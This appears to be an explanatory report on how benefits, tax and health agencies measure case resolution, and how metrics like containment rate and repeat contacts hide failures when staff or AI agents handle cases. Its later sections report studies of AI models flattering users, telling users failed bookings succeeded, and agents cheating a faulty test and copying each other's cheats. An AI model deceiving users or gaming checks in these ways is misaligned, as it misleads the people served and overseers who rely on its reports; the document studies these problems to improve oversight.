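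Under the VA's manual, a "closed" claim is complete and no further action is possible. In an estimated 410 cases, staff closed the end product before making the final decision, so unfinished work disappeared from the count of pending claims. As with the NHS's unreported removals, the count could not distinguish finished work from abandoned work. These cases date from 2024, so the 2026 drive did not cause them. The auditors blamed poor letter templates and missing checks, and did not examine whether production goals contributed.

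### Social Security judges and the quicker decision

If the VA's quotas push staff towards one kind of decision, it is probably denial. Staff can quickly deny a claim for lack of evidence if nobody looks for the missing evidence, but to grant one they must also set a rating and a start date. At the Social Security Administration, the pressure may instead push judges towards granting claims.

Administrative law judges at the US Social Security Administration hear appeals from people whose disability claims the agency has refused. In 2007 the agency asked each judge to decide 500 to 700 cases a year, which allows about three to four hours per case to read the file, hold the hearing and reach a decision. The judges' union sued over the target in 2013. Its president, Randall Frye, told the Associated Press that an approval might run to three pages while a denial usually took 15 or 20. Claimants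 can also appeal a denial further, but they rarely appeal a full approval.

Suppose an approval takes a judge two hours and a denial four and a half. In a 2,000-hour year, a judge who approves 30% of cases can decide 533, one who approves 50% can decide 615, and one who approves 70% can decide 727. The first judge barely meets the agency's expectation and the last exceeds it, even if all three work equally hard. A judge who is behind can catch up fastest by approving the doubtful cases.

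No court has tested whether this happened. A federal appeals court rejected the lawsuit in 2015, ruling that it was a complaint about working conditions, which federal employees have to pursue in other ways. Overall approval rates don't fit the theory well, since they fell from roughly 60% around 2010 to less than half by the middle of the decade while the expectation stayed the same. The agency was scrutinising judges' decisions more closely in those years, and that seems to have mattered more than any pressure to approve claims.

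### Reconsiderations and tribunals in the UK

Personal Independence Payment (PIP) helps people in the UK with the extra costs of a disability or long-term illness. Someone who disagrees with a decision must first ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to reconsider it, and can then appeal to an independent tribunal. The official who reconsiders a case can usually finish fastest by leaving the decision unchanged, because changing it means scoring the person again and explaining why.

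In 2017 the DWP disclosed, in reply to a freedom of information request, that it also had a performance measure for staff to uphold 80% of original decisions at reconsideration. Staff upheld 87.5% in the year to March 2017, and the DWP dropped the measure later that year. Good first decisions should lead to a high share being upheld, but staff who know the expected share can also reach it without looking at the evidence.

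DWP statistics for 2025 show that only about a quarter of PIP reconsiderations changed the award, while tribunal statistics for the same year show that about two-thirds of the PIP appeals that reached a hearing went in the claimant's favour. Neither figure measures how often the DWP's original decisions are right. People who go on to a hearing are a small, determined group who can give the tribunal evidence the DWP never saw, and some decisions upheld at reconsideration are later overturned. Suppose 100 people ask for reconsideration, 25 succeed, and 30 of the other 75 go on to a hearing. If 20 of them win, 45 of the original 100 decisions have changed, and nobody independent has reviewed the cases of the 45 people who gave up.

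### Measuring which way the errors go

A quota tends to favour whichever decision is quicker, and that depends on the job. For the Philadelphia official, the quicker decision was to accept whatever a colleague had written, so the errors included both wrongful approvals and wrongful denials. A single accuracy rate can't show which decision a quota has favoured. In the next table, three invented offices each decide 100 claims, 60 of them from people entitled to the benefit.

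| Office | Claims approved | Entitled people refused | Others approved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10 of 60 (17%) | 0 of 40 | 90% |
| B | 70 | 0 of 60 | 10 of 40 (25%) | 90% |
| C | 60 | 5 of 60 (8%) | 5 of 40 (13%) | 90% |

All three offices are equally accurate, but office A leaves ten people without money they are due and office B pays ten people who don't qualify. Office C approves the right number of claims, so its approval rate and total spending look correct even though ten people got the wrong decision.

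The published evidence on the VA is mixed. Denials have risen, and lawyers and staff describe careless refusals. But *Errors in disability cases for 'painful scars' resulted in overpayment* (Barrett, 2026) reports on a review that found 17,900 cases with at least one error in the year to May 2025, and these errors led the VA to overpay veterans. Nobody has published the two rates in the table for all VA claims before and after the drive, so it is unclear whether faster decisions have cost veterans money overall.

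To get those rates, an agency has to check random samples of both approvals and refusals and record who lost out from each error. Appeals can't replace the sample of approvals, because people rarely appeal a decision that pays them too much.

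## What counts as resolved when an AI agent handles the case

Production quotas encourage caseworkers to make whichever decision is quicker. An AI agent can finish a case even faster, because the person may give up and leave. A veteran whose claim the VA denies gets a letter and can appeal, but someone who closes a chat window has no decision to appeal, and many systems count that conversation as a success.

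### Five figures and the events behind them

For each conversation, an AI agent's software logs the messages, the records the agent looked up or changed, any transfer to staff, and the time of each event. Agencies and suppliers calculate five common figures from these logs, user surveys and bills.

| Figure | What triggers the count | Failures it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Containment rate | The conversation ends with no transfer to staff | The person gave up, believed a wrong answer or went to another office |
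| Automated resolution | The system marks the request as settled, because the person confirmed it or stopped replying | Wrong answers that people believed and, where silence counts, people who gave up |
| Handle time | The last message, or the moment the software closes the conversation | Quick wrong answers and early exits, which both shorten the average |
| User rating | The person presses a button or answers a question at the end | Wrong answers that sounded convincing; people who left before the question appeared |
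| Cost per contact | The agency divides its spending by the number of conversations | Return visits, because each one adds another cheap contact |

Suppose 100 people ask a benefits office's AI agent for help, and it transfers 20 of them to staff. Of the other 80 people, 40 get what the rules entitle them to, 15 leave with a wrong answer that they believe, 15 give up, and 10 follow advice to contact an office that can't help them. The containment rate is 80%, but the agent has correctly resolved only 40 cases.

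The cost figure has the same problem. If each conversation costs 50p and each transfer to staff costs another £8, the office spends £210 on 100 contacts, or £2.10 per contact. If staff correctly resolve 16 of their 20 cases, the office has helped 56 people at £3.75 each. Some of the other 44 will come back, which will raise total spending but lower the average cost per contact.

### When silence counts as a resolution

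Suppliers that charge for each resolution have to define the term in their contracts. In 2025 the software company Intercom charged 99 cents for each resolution by its AI agent, Fin. It counted a conversation as resolved if the customer confirmed the answer was satisfactory, or if the customer left after the agent's last answer without asking for more help. Its competitor Zendesk also charged for conversations in which the customer fell silent, but it first waited 72 hours and had a language model check whether the agent had dealt with the request.

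Counting silence as resolution is reasonable for some services, because few people who ask a shop where their parcel is write back to confirm that they now know. In the benefits example, though, a supplier that counts silence could bill for all 80 people who never reached staff.

Counting only confirmed resolutions would not solve the problem. Suppose 60% of the people with a right answer confirm it, as do 60% of those who believe a wrong one. The system records 33 resolutions, nine of them wrong, and misses 16 people the agent helped. A language model that reads the transcripts could probably identify the 15 people who gave up and perhaps the ten who went elsewhere. It would struggle to identify the 15 wrong answers unless it could also check each person's records and the rules.

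A 72-hour wait is also too short for many public services. If an AI agent sets Ruth's housing benefit at £520 instead of £620, she may not notice until the next payment arrives, up to a month later. By then the system has counted her case as resolved.

### The IRS code for "resolved or deflected"

The part of the IRS that collects overdue tax runs a scripted chatbot that can pass people to a live chat with staff. When a live chat ends, the employee has to choose one of three codes, according to TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026). One code, "resolved or deflected", covers both taxpayers who got what they needed and those the employee referred to another part of the IRS.

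The IRS also leaves out people who give up before an employee joins the chat. The auditors put them back in:

| How the live chat ended, February 2023 to December 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| Resolved or deflected | 290,181 |
| Taxpayer left before reaching an employee | 136,838 |
| Disconnected | 127,288 |
| Employee told the taxpayer to phone instead | 81,377 |

The auditors found that 46% of chats ended as resolved or deflected. Excluding people who left early, the share is 290,181 of 498,846, or 58%. Both percentages are rough because employees sometimes chose several codes or none, and the records show 22,628 more outcomes than chats.

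The handle times were also wrong. If an employee forgot to close a chat, the software kept it open for up to four hours, which may be why one report showed an employee handling 603 chats at once when the system allows three. The IRS made the live chat permanent in June 2025 without setting any performance measures for it. Officials also credited chatbots with reducing phone calls, but TIGTA found they had no analysis to support this.

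The auditors also tested the chatbot with 53 search terms, and it gave an inadequate answer or none to 44 of them. When they typed "debit card", it repeated its opening menu. A taxpayer who gave up at that point would raise the containment rate.

### Automated calls at Social Security

Automation handled about 300,000 calls a month to the Social Security Administration's national phone line in the year to September 2024, and almost 2.9 million a month the following year, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General. The agency had moved to a new phone system in August 2024, which includes a conversational bot that answers 74 common questions. Callers can also use automated menus to check a claim or order a replacement Medicare card.

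In the second of those years, automation handled 34.7 million calls and staff handled about 33 million. Automation handled 37% of the calls the agency received but 51% of those it counted as served.

The agency served 65% more callers than the year before, and automation accounts for all of the increase. Based on the published totals, staff served roughly 37 million callers in the earlier year and about 4 million fewer in the later one. This comparison is approximate because the earlier figures come from a different phone system and the auditors did not check them. The commissioner, Frank Bisignano, told Fox News that "we're doing twice as many calls", but whether that means better service depends on what happened on the automated calls.

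The agency counts a call as served by automation if the caller gets a response or completes a task and does not go on to an employee. It counts a call as abandoned in the automated system only if the caller hangs up before getting a response or completing a task. Someone who asks about an overpayment, hears a general answer that doesn't apply to their case and hangs up would therefore count as served.

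John McGing had a similar call when he rang on behalf of his son to ask how to avoid overpayments that the government might later reclaim. KFF Health News reports that whatever he said, the bot gave him stock answers to general questions, and pressing keys on his phone did nothing.

For part of the year the agency also counted each option a caller chose as a separate call, so one person asking about two things counted twice. It corrected this in April 2025. According to AARP, which represents older Americans, automation handled 1.6 million calls in September 2025, far below the year's average of 2.9 million a month. A surge in calls early in the year, after a change in the law, explains some of the difference. If the agency never revised the figures for the earlier months, double counting explains some of it too.

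The 40% the agency announced for the year to September 2026 may not show further growth. *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) attributes it to call routing as well as voice recognition, and routing a call does not answer the caller's question.

The agency's evidence on resolution comes from a survey after the call, which it offers only to callers who spoke to an employee. In the year to September 2025, 87% of respondents said the agency had resolved their issue on the first contact. Callers who dealt only with automation can leave comments on the agency's website, where it collects feedback on all its services together.

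The 87% therefore describes at most half of the callers whom the agency says it served. If the respondents were typical of everyone who spoke to staff, about 28.8 million of those callers had their issue resolved. The resolution rate for all callers served could be anywhere from 42% to 94%, depending on how many of the 34.7 million automated calls were resolved. The lower end is unlikely because automation probably did well on simple requests such as claim status, but the survey can't be used to narrow the range.

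Advocates and representatives who deal with the agency for a living give a less favourable account. In *Social Security Administration Customer Service Challenges* (2026), a June survey of this group, nearly half said they could rarely or never resolve a client's issue with a single contact. Their clients tend to have complicated cases, so the survey is weak evidence about the average caller, but it suggests that the 87% is a poor guide to how hard cases fare.

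### What the IRS measures about its bots

Many IRS phone lines use voicebots, which let callers speak their questions. According to the National Taxpayer Advocate's *Annual Report to Congress*, 69.7 million callers used one in the year to September 2025, and 34.3 million of them needed a transfer to an employee. If containment meant only that no transfer took place, the containment rate would be 51%.

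The IRS division that runs the voicebots for overdue tax uses a stricter definition. It counts calls that the voicebot contained or resolved, and its rate was 2.98%. The 51% rate covers a different group of phone lines, so part of the gap may come from the kinds of calls. Even so, a gap this large shows that a containment rate means little without its definition.

The IRS also publishes a "level of service" for automation, which was 70.5% in the year to early September 2025. The numerator adds the calls employees answered, the recorded messages callers heard, and the calls automated systems completed. A caller who hears a recorded message therefore counts as served, even if the message didn't help.

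Between January and August 2025, 80% of chatbot users who answered a survey question said the chatbot was not helpful, and 49% of respondents who used the refund-tracking voicebot said the voicebot was not. Annoyed users may be more likely to respond, so the true shares could be lower. When a voicebot transfers a call, the IRS can't pass on what the caller has already said. The caller has to start again, which adds to the employee's handle time.

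The Taxpayer Advocate recommended that by the end of September 2026 the IRS adopt a measure for bots that covers service quality and whether the IRS resolved the taxpayer's issue. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *MSP #3*, the IRS answered that it already asks users of both kinds of bot whether they were satisfied, whether the bot was easy to use and whether it helped with their issue. The Advocate replied that satisfaction surveys are of limited use because the IRS needs to find out why some interactions fail. The Advocate's office recorded the recommendation as partially adopted and closed it.

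Asking people whether the bot helped with their issue does measure more than satisfaction, as the IRS argues, but someone who has just received a wrong answer may well say yes. TIGTA found that the IRS's overdue-tax chatbot asks people two questions and thanks them for helping to improve the service, but officials said they neither collect nor review the responses.

The IRS's newer measures don't track whether taxpayers' issues were resolved either. In January 2026 it replaced its old level of service for phone calls with an "Assistor Service Rate", which differs only in including live chats (TIGTA, 2026). The IRS also planned to introduce a "Customer Response Rate" by October 2026. This adds the calls and chats that employees answer to the paper cases they close, and divides the total by everything that came in. The IRS describes the result as the percentage of inquiries resolved, but an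 answered call counts whether or not it resolves the issue. The Advocate replied that the new rate must also measure whether the IRS resolved the taxpayer's issue.

### Checking answers instead of counting conversations

GOV.UK Chat is a better example because reviewers read some of its answers. In the Government Digital Service's first pilot, whose results it published in January 2024, nearly 70% of users found the answers useful, but the team judged that the assistant was not yet accurate enough for official guidance. Some users also played down the risk of mistakes because they trusted GOV.UK. Review matters because users may give a wrong answer on a government website a good rating and make no further contact, so neither the user rating nor the containment rate would detect the error.

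HMRC surveys customers on whether they managed to do what they needed, which is closer to an outcome than containment is. But its 87% figure for digital services combines all of those services, and the answers still depend on customers knowing whether their tax is right.

The VA uses automation at an earlier stage, to help staff decide claims. Its Automated Decision Support system searches a veteran's file and federal records, then summarizes the evidence for the person who sets the disability rating. The system covers more than 170 types of condition and is part of a $485 million contract with IBM. Paul Shute, who used to run the VA's benefits automation, told The War Horse that gathering and making sense of evidence took up most of the time a claim was pending. Speeding up that stage could help veterans a great deal.

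The summary may leave something out, and a rater under a production quota has little reason to search the file again. In 2023 the VA's inspector general found that the system missed relevant information, failed to recognise duplicates and picked up false evidence, which led to inaccurate decisions. The VA then made changes, and the inspector general accepted its progress in December 2025. Jason Anderson, who used the system as a claims rater until May 2025, found it "really hit or miss". He could process more claims with it but often had to find what it had missed, and he doubted that it had improved quality.

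The VA's published accuracy figures cover claims with and without automation, so they can't show whether the system has raised or lowered accuracy. The VA had also planned a tool that would propose a rating for staff to approve, but it has paused that project indefinitely.

### Tuning an agent on the metric

These figures can do more damage when a supplier uses them to change how an AI agent behaves than when they only describe its work. Suppose a supplier labels every past conversation that ended without a transfer as a success and trains the model to write similar replies. In the invented benefits example, 80 of the 100 conversations would get that label, but 40 of those were failures. Half of the "good" examples would therefore train the model to give wrong answers, wear people down or send them elsewhere.

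This can happen without training the agent. A manager might test two versions and keep the one with higher containment. If that version scores higher because it makes the option to speak to a person harder to find, the manager has chosen a worse service without anyone intending it.

A caseworker judged on the same metric has reasons not to game it. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, people do some unmeasured work willingly, and some clinicians in New Zealand refused to take patients off the screen early to meet a target. An AI agent has no professional body and no licence or career to protect. Its training may have given it rules that have a similar effect, such as being honest about what it doesn't know, but further training on a flawed metric can weaken them.

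An automated system's errors can also affect far more cases than one official's. The Philadelphia official who approved claims without checking them affected about 85,300 claims in three years. If the automation at Social Security gave a wrong answer on 1% of its calls, that would affect about 29,000 calls a month. But a consistent fault is easier to find in a sample than the scattered errors of hundreds of staff, and one correction fixes it for every later caller.

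Researchers have found this kind of problem for years in models that learn from human ratings. In 2023 Sharma, Tong and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic showed that AI assistants tended to agree with users' stated views. People who compared answers often preferred the one that matched the user's opinion, so training on their preferences rewards agreement. They also sometimes preferred a well-written wrong answer to a correct one.

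Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model made bookings through a system that sometimes failed. Users rated the model before they could find out whether the booking had gone through, and it learned to tell them it had succeeded even when it had failed. An agent that tells Ruth it has updated her claim when it hasn't would get good ratings in the same way. The researchers also found that when only 2% of the simulated users were easy to manipulate, a model could learn to treat only those users badly, which a small random sample of conversations could easily miss.

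The same pressure has affected a product that hundreds of millions of people use. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had become too flattering. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signals that limited flattery.

### How a shortcut spreads between agents

Shortcuts can also spread without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents that used models from several companies. The agents solved programming problems, and software tested their code. One test was faulty, so correct code failed it. An agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code just to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

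When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of past work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the teams' instructions, which told agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in a team that had an empty record and no such sentence. A benefits agency might similarly encourage an AI agent to cheat by telling it that a conversation counts as resolved when the person stops replying.

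Agents then copied each other. Once the record showed a teammate's cheat with the label "accepted", 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat helped less than one might expect:

| What agents saw or experienced | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An accepted cheat, followed by a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68%, down from 96% without the note |
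| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| A new problem, after an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation | 70%, compared with 32% for agents who had seen no earlier cheat |
| A new problem, for a fresh agent with only the first agent's notes | 39%, compared with 32% |

Vaid also connected agents in 12 networks of 256, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later, even though no label showed that the system had accepted it. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

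Warnings from other agents limited the spread of cheating. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating stayed at 12%. In smaller teams, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat if nobody objected, 12 after one warning and two after a second. Cheating also depended heavily on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. Other researchers, using a different set-up, found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did, so an agency can't assume that a model will behave the same way in its own service.

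All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Both choices make it hard to say how often this would happen in a benefits office. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, none of them cheated.

The experiments are most relevant to services where AI agents read notes on earlier cases, because the case status could work like the "accepted" label. Suppose an agent skips Ruth's second payslip, sets £520, and the system marks her case as resolved because she stops replying. Another agent reading her file for a similar claim might skip the payslip too. If Vaid's results carry over, correcting the status later would reduce the copying but not stop it, so the agency would also need to remove the bad example from the notes or attach a clear warning to it.

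## Following each case to its end

If an AI agent wrongly sets Ruth's benefit at £520 and the system marks her case as resolved, the agency can correct the error only if someone looks at the case again. Staff have no reason to reopen it from the conversation log alone, because the wrong payment goes out weeks later from a different system. An outcome record connects the conversation to the payment. It is a table with one row for each request, containing the result the person should get, every contact they made about it, why the case closed, and what staff found when they checked later.

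### Writing down the right result

The agency begins by writing, for each type of request, the end state that counts as correct resolution. An end state has to be something staff can look up, such as a payment of the right amount by a certain date. Here are four invented examples for a benefits office:

| Request | End state | Where staff check | When they check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report a fall in earnings | The new amount and the arrears reach the person's account within four weeks | Payment records | After the second payment at the new rate |
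| Change an address | Every system that sends letters or payments holds the new address | Each of those systems | After the next letter goes out |
| Ask whether help with rent is available | Anyone who qualifies has put in a claim | Claims received | After a month |
| Ask for an increase the rules don't allow | The person has a refusal letter with the right reason and the appeal deadline | Letters sent | After the appeal deadline |

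The question about rent is the hardest to follow up, because someone wrongly told that they don't qualify won't claim, and the agency will have no record of the error. For Ruth's request, staff can easily check that a payment went out, but they have to audit the decision to know whether £620 is the right amount.

### Linking contacts to cases

Ruth might hang up on the phone line, try the AI agent, post her payslips and then visit the office. If four systems log these contacts separately, the office sees four short contacts instead of one unsolved problem. A case number links these contacts if staff and the AI agent create one at the first contact and ask for it afterwards. The number should identify the request as well as the person, so that if Ruth writes a week later about something else, her first request isn't counted as a failure.

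Organisations that don't share a case number have to link their records by matching people. In *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice*, Lewis, Stone and colleagues (2021) did this for NHS 111, England's phone line for urgent medical problems. They linked hospital records to 3.6 million calls about adults in Yorkshire and the Humber between 2013 and 2017. They then checked whether each patient visited a major A&E department within 48 hours of the call, and whether they were then admitted.

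| Result of the call | Calls | Went to A&E within 48 hours | Admitted, as a share of those who went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to look after themselves or see a GP, pharmacist or similar | 2,767,106 | 10.5% | 36.7% |
| Advice to go to A&E | 241,174 | 68.6% | 15.8% |
| Ambulance sent | 417,537 | 69.7% | 50.9% |

About 106,000 NHS 111 calls that ended with low-urgency advice were followed by a hospital admission within days. The service's own figures would count these as completed calls. Hospitals also admitted a larger share of the people who went to A&E against NHS 111's advice than of those it had sent there.

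The advice was not necessarily wrong in all 106,000 cases. Some patients will have got worse after the call, and people who ignore advice to stay at home probably feel sicker than those who follow it. Admission is also an imperfect sign of serious illness, since hospitals admitted some patients to meet the four-hour target. But the count also leaves out some failures, because the researchers could not see visits to smaller units or to hospitals outside the region.

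The matching itself went in steps, from strict to loose:

1. Give an ID to each distinct pair of NHS number (a patient's unique number) and date of birth.
2. If a record has an NHS number but no date of birth, match it using the approximate year of birth.
3. Match what remains by the hospital's own patient number and date of birth.
4. Then match by name, sex, date of birth and postcode.
5. Then match by sex, date of birth and postcode alone.
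6. Group any leftover records that agree with each other in the same ways, and give every other record its own ID.

Each looser step finds more true matches but also risks linking records from two different people. Twin sisters at the same address have the same sex, date of birth and postcode. The researchers accepted a loose match only if it pointed to a single ID. This helps unless only one twin already has an ID, in which case the other's records could be linked to it.

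Missed matches matter more for an agency judging its own service. If a caller goes to A&E but her records aren't linked, she looks like someone who followed the advice and got better. Poor matching tends to make a service look good, so an agency should have staff check a sample of its matches and non-matches by hand.

### Callers who never identify themselves

Nearly 18% of calls to NHS 111 in 2022 ended before the caller reached an adviser. Pilbery, Lewis and Simpson (2026), in *Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111 who end the call*, traced some of these people in Bradford. Analysts at the ambulance service identified about 80% of the callers by searching records of completed calls from the year before and the month after the abandoned call. The study excluded the other 20%, who probably used the service rarely, since the method depended on finding another call.

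Of 19,056 callers who hung up, 7.2% went to A&E within 72 hours, compared with 21% of callers who got through. Those who hung up also arrived later. The researchers classed 1,099 of their visits as unavoidable, meaning that the tests, treatment or referral they received needed a major A&E department. The gap in attendance has several possible causes. NHS 111 tells some callers to go to A&E, those who hang up may be less ill, and some may have used the NHS 111 website, but the researchers had no data on its use.

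An agency should keep people it can't identify in the denominator and report the success rate as a range. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people never give a name, and 590 of the other 900 get the right result. Leaving out the 100 gives a rate of 66%. With them included, the true rate could be anywhere from 59% to 69%.

The agency could also ask callers for less information. In *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service*, the Taxpayer Advocate Service suggests asking callers at the start whether they would take a survey and leave contact details, so the IRS could reach them even if the line dropped. The IRS replied that it can't reliably tell whether the taxpayer, the representative or a fault ended a call, and it did not adopt the recommendation to track disconnections.

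Privacy law limits how far an agency can follow a case. US law forbids the IRS to disclose tax information to anyone unauthorised, so a taxpayer who hasn't proved their identity in a live chat can get only general answers. According to TIGTA, the IRS has tested letting people prove their identity partway through a chat, but someone who first needs to create an online account may take 15 to 20 minutes. Many people would leave before then, so requiring proof of identity for a simple question may drive away more people than it lets the agency track.

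The NHS 111 researchers had approval to use patients' records without individual consent, and their data did not identify anyone. They could count the failures, but this sensible protection prevented them from calling the patients. An agency that wants to fix failures as well as count them needs a few authorised staff who can identify the people in its outcome records.

### Recording why each case closed

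Closure reasons should at least distinguish cases where the person got what they asked for, was ineligible under the rules, withdrew, stopped replying, or was sent to another office, as well as duplicate cases. Where possible, the system should take the reason from the records. For example, it should record "paid" only after the payment has gone out, whatever the AI agent wrote in the chat.

A badly defined code can greatly distort outcome data. In the NHS 111 data, the "self-care" category included people given self-care advice, which is meant for the mildest problems, but also people who ended the call before getting any advice. In the adult study, 18.2% of callers in this category went to A&E, compared with 8.5% of those told to see a GP or similar.

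Lewis, Simpson and colleagues (2025) separated the two groups in a later study of 972,221 calls about children, *Clinical advisors at NHS 111 improve accuracy for paediatric patients*. They found that a heavily used code, "Not recommended to attend other service", marked calls that the caller had ended early. Only 2.7% of the children whose families got self-care advice went to A&E, compared with 28.7% of those whose families ended the call. The combined rate was 17.2%, close to the adult figure. Adults may behave differently, but most of the people in the adult study for whom self-care advice seemed to fail probably never received any.

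The IRS has even less information about its live chats. TIGTA found that the agency can't determine why so many chats end unresolved, because staff have nowhere to record the reason when they send a taxpayer to the phone line. In January 2026 the IRS introduced new category and resolution codes, and it plans to work with its supplier to prevent blank and multiple entries.

### How long to wait before checking

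The waiting period has to be long enough for a failure to show. Someone with a wrong benefit payment may need a month to notice, while a sick person can end up in hospital the same evening. In the adult NHS 111 study, 87% of the A&E visits that followed self-care advice came within four hours of the call. Among people told to see a GP or similar within 24 hours, 51% of the visits came within four hours and 14% came on the second day.

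These percentages cover only visits within 48 hours, so they leave out anyone who came on the third day. The children's study also covered admissions within a week. Hospitals admitted 42,204 children straight from an A&E visit in the first 48 hours, and another 28,436 within seven days by other routes or after a later visit. The shorter follow-up would have missed 40% of the admissions.

An agency can set the follow-up period by tracking a few hundred early cases for much longer than it intends to track the rest, perhaps six months, and noting when each failure came to light. If nine in ten failures appear by day 45, then 45 days is a reasonable period for that type of request. A much longer period would delay the results and pick up problems unrelated to the original contact.

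Some cases will still be open when the period ends. Suppose that of 100 requests made in March, 60 have ended correctly after four weeks, 15 have ended wrongly and 25 are open. The office could report that 80% of closed cases ended correctly, but only 60% of the people who asked have what they were due. If the end state includes a four-week limit, the open cases are already failures, even though staff still have to finish them. The children's study left out 2,303 calls in which the family was due to speak to a clinician but had no record of doing so. That was reasonable for comparing types of adviser, but an agency tracking outcomes should count those families as unresolved.

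Recent cases raise a similar problem, because they have had less time to fail. Take 100 people who contacted the office 28 days ago and 100 who did so 14 days ago. In their first 14 days, 25 from each group come back. Of the 75 left in the older group, 15 more come back by day 28. Dividing all 65 returns by 200 people gives 32.5%, which is too low. The correct calculation works out the chance of staying away in each fortnight and multiplies:

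1 − (150/200) × (60/75) = 1 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 40%.

Statisticians call this time-to-event analysis, and Pilbery and colleagues used a version of it. The method lets an agency include its newest cases without counting them as successes.

### What the repeat-contact rate misses

Many services use a simpler measure, the repeat-contact rate, the share of people who come back within a set period. It needs only contact logs and catches much of the failure demand that a containment rate hides. But it misses people who were not helped and did not come back.

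Suppose 1,000 people contact an AI agent and it passes 250 of them to staff, who settle 200 of those cases correctly. The other 750 end with the agent:

| What happened | People | Came back within 14 days | Did not come back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got the right result | 450 | 0 | 450 |
| Got a wrong answer | 120 | 30 | 90 |
| Gave up | 180 | 110 | 70 |
| Total | 750 | 140 | 610 |

The containment rate is 75%. Correct resolution is (450 + 200)/1,000, or 65%. The repeat-contact rate is 140/750, or 19%. Counting everyone who didn't make contact again as resolved would suggest that the agent resolved 81% of the cases it kept, but it resolved only 60%. The other 21% are the 160 people whose cases went unresolved but who didn't make contact again, most of them because they believed a wrong answer.

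The repeat-contact rate can also improve when the service gets worse. If the agent becomes so frustrating that 100 of the 140 people who used to come back stop doing so, the rate drops to 5% and the agent appears to resolve 95% of its cases. If the agency instead sends everyone a message asking them to check their next payment and reply if it looks wrong, the rate rises even though more people receive the correct amount.

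Tax advisers follow their clients' cases, so they don't have to infer from repeat contacts whether a matter was resolved. *Tackling HMRC's customer service challenge* (2024), a report by the British professional bodies CIOT and ICAEW, found that only 33% of the contacts that got through to HMRC fully resolved the matter.

### Finding the people who stay silent

Some silent failures show up in records that the agency or a neighbouring one already holds. The UK's DWP used Housing Benefit records to look for pensioners who seemed entitled to another benefit, Pension Credit, but were not receiving it. It invited a sample of them to claim, and at least 267 households did so successfully (DWP, 2024). Based on a refined part of the sample, DWP estimated that writing to everyone in the same position would lead to between 32,000 and 41,000 more successful claims, or 28% to 35% of the people contacted.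 On that estimate, most of the people flagged would either not claim or not qualify. An agency could run the same search on people who asked its AI agent about a benefit and never applied.

Other people receive a benefit but get too little. DWP's *Unfulfilled eligibility in the benefit system* (2026) estimates how much more claimants could receive if the department had accurate information about their circumstances. For the year to March 2025, the total was about £3.7 billion, or 1.3% of benefit spending. DWP attributes this to what claimants did or didn't report. If an AI agent wrongly told a claimant not to bother reporting a change, the claimant would fall into the same group, and only a link to the conversation would show that the agent had given the wrong advice.

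Missed deadlines are easier to trace. If 400 people ask the agent how to renew a claim and 340 renewals arrive on time, the agency has 60 people to look into, some of whom no longer want the benefit. For later debts, whenever the agency issues a penalty or a demand to repay, staff can check whether the person used the agent beforehand and what it told them. The agency should also compare the rate of such debts among people who used the agent with the rate among similar people who didn't, since some would have run into debt anyway.

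For the rest, staff have to ring people. In the example above, 610 people did not come back. If staff choose 100 of them at random and check each case, they should find about 26 failures. That gives an estimate of around 160 silent failures among the 610, with a 95% range of roughly 110 to 210. At 15 minutes a case, the work takes 25 hours. Staff need to look at the person's record during the call, because the 90 people who believe a wrong answer would say the problem was solved.

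### Tests that compare the final database

Developers use the same idea to test AI agents before release. Tau-bench, from the AI company Sierra, gives an agent customer-service requests for an airline, a shop or a phone company. A language model plays the customer, following written instructions about what to request. The agent talks with this customer and looks up or changes records under a written policy. At the end, software compares the database with what it should contain. An agent that says it has cancelled a booking but hasn't will fail, even if the customer sounds pleased.

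The strongest models now pass most of these tasks. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) translated the test into Japanese and repaired it in *J-tau*. Claude Fable 5 completed 91% of the airline tasks, 85% of the retail tasks and 99% of the phone-company tasks.

Repairs to the test revealed that about 10% of the original airline and retail tasks were invalid. In some, the instructions didn't specify which payment card to use, but the scoring accepted only one, so an agent had to guess the right card to pass. On six repaired airline tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28% in the English original and 78% in the Japanese version. An agency that defines the correct end state for each case can make the same mistake if it overlooks that a request may have more than one right result.

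The researchers also found a denominator error in the original scoring, which dropped any run in which the model kept giving an empty reply. Half of the airline runs for one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, ended that way. The model scored 93.3% under the original method and 28.7% when the researchers counted such runs as failures.

Agents do much worse on harder versions. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 97 tasks at a fictional bank whose rules are spread over about 700 documents. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks to freeze a card, but the rules for that card require the agent to cancel it. At launch in March 2026, the best agent completed 25.5% of the tasks. When agents were given the right documents, the best score was 39.7%. By December the top score was 51.3%, according to Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*.

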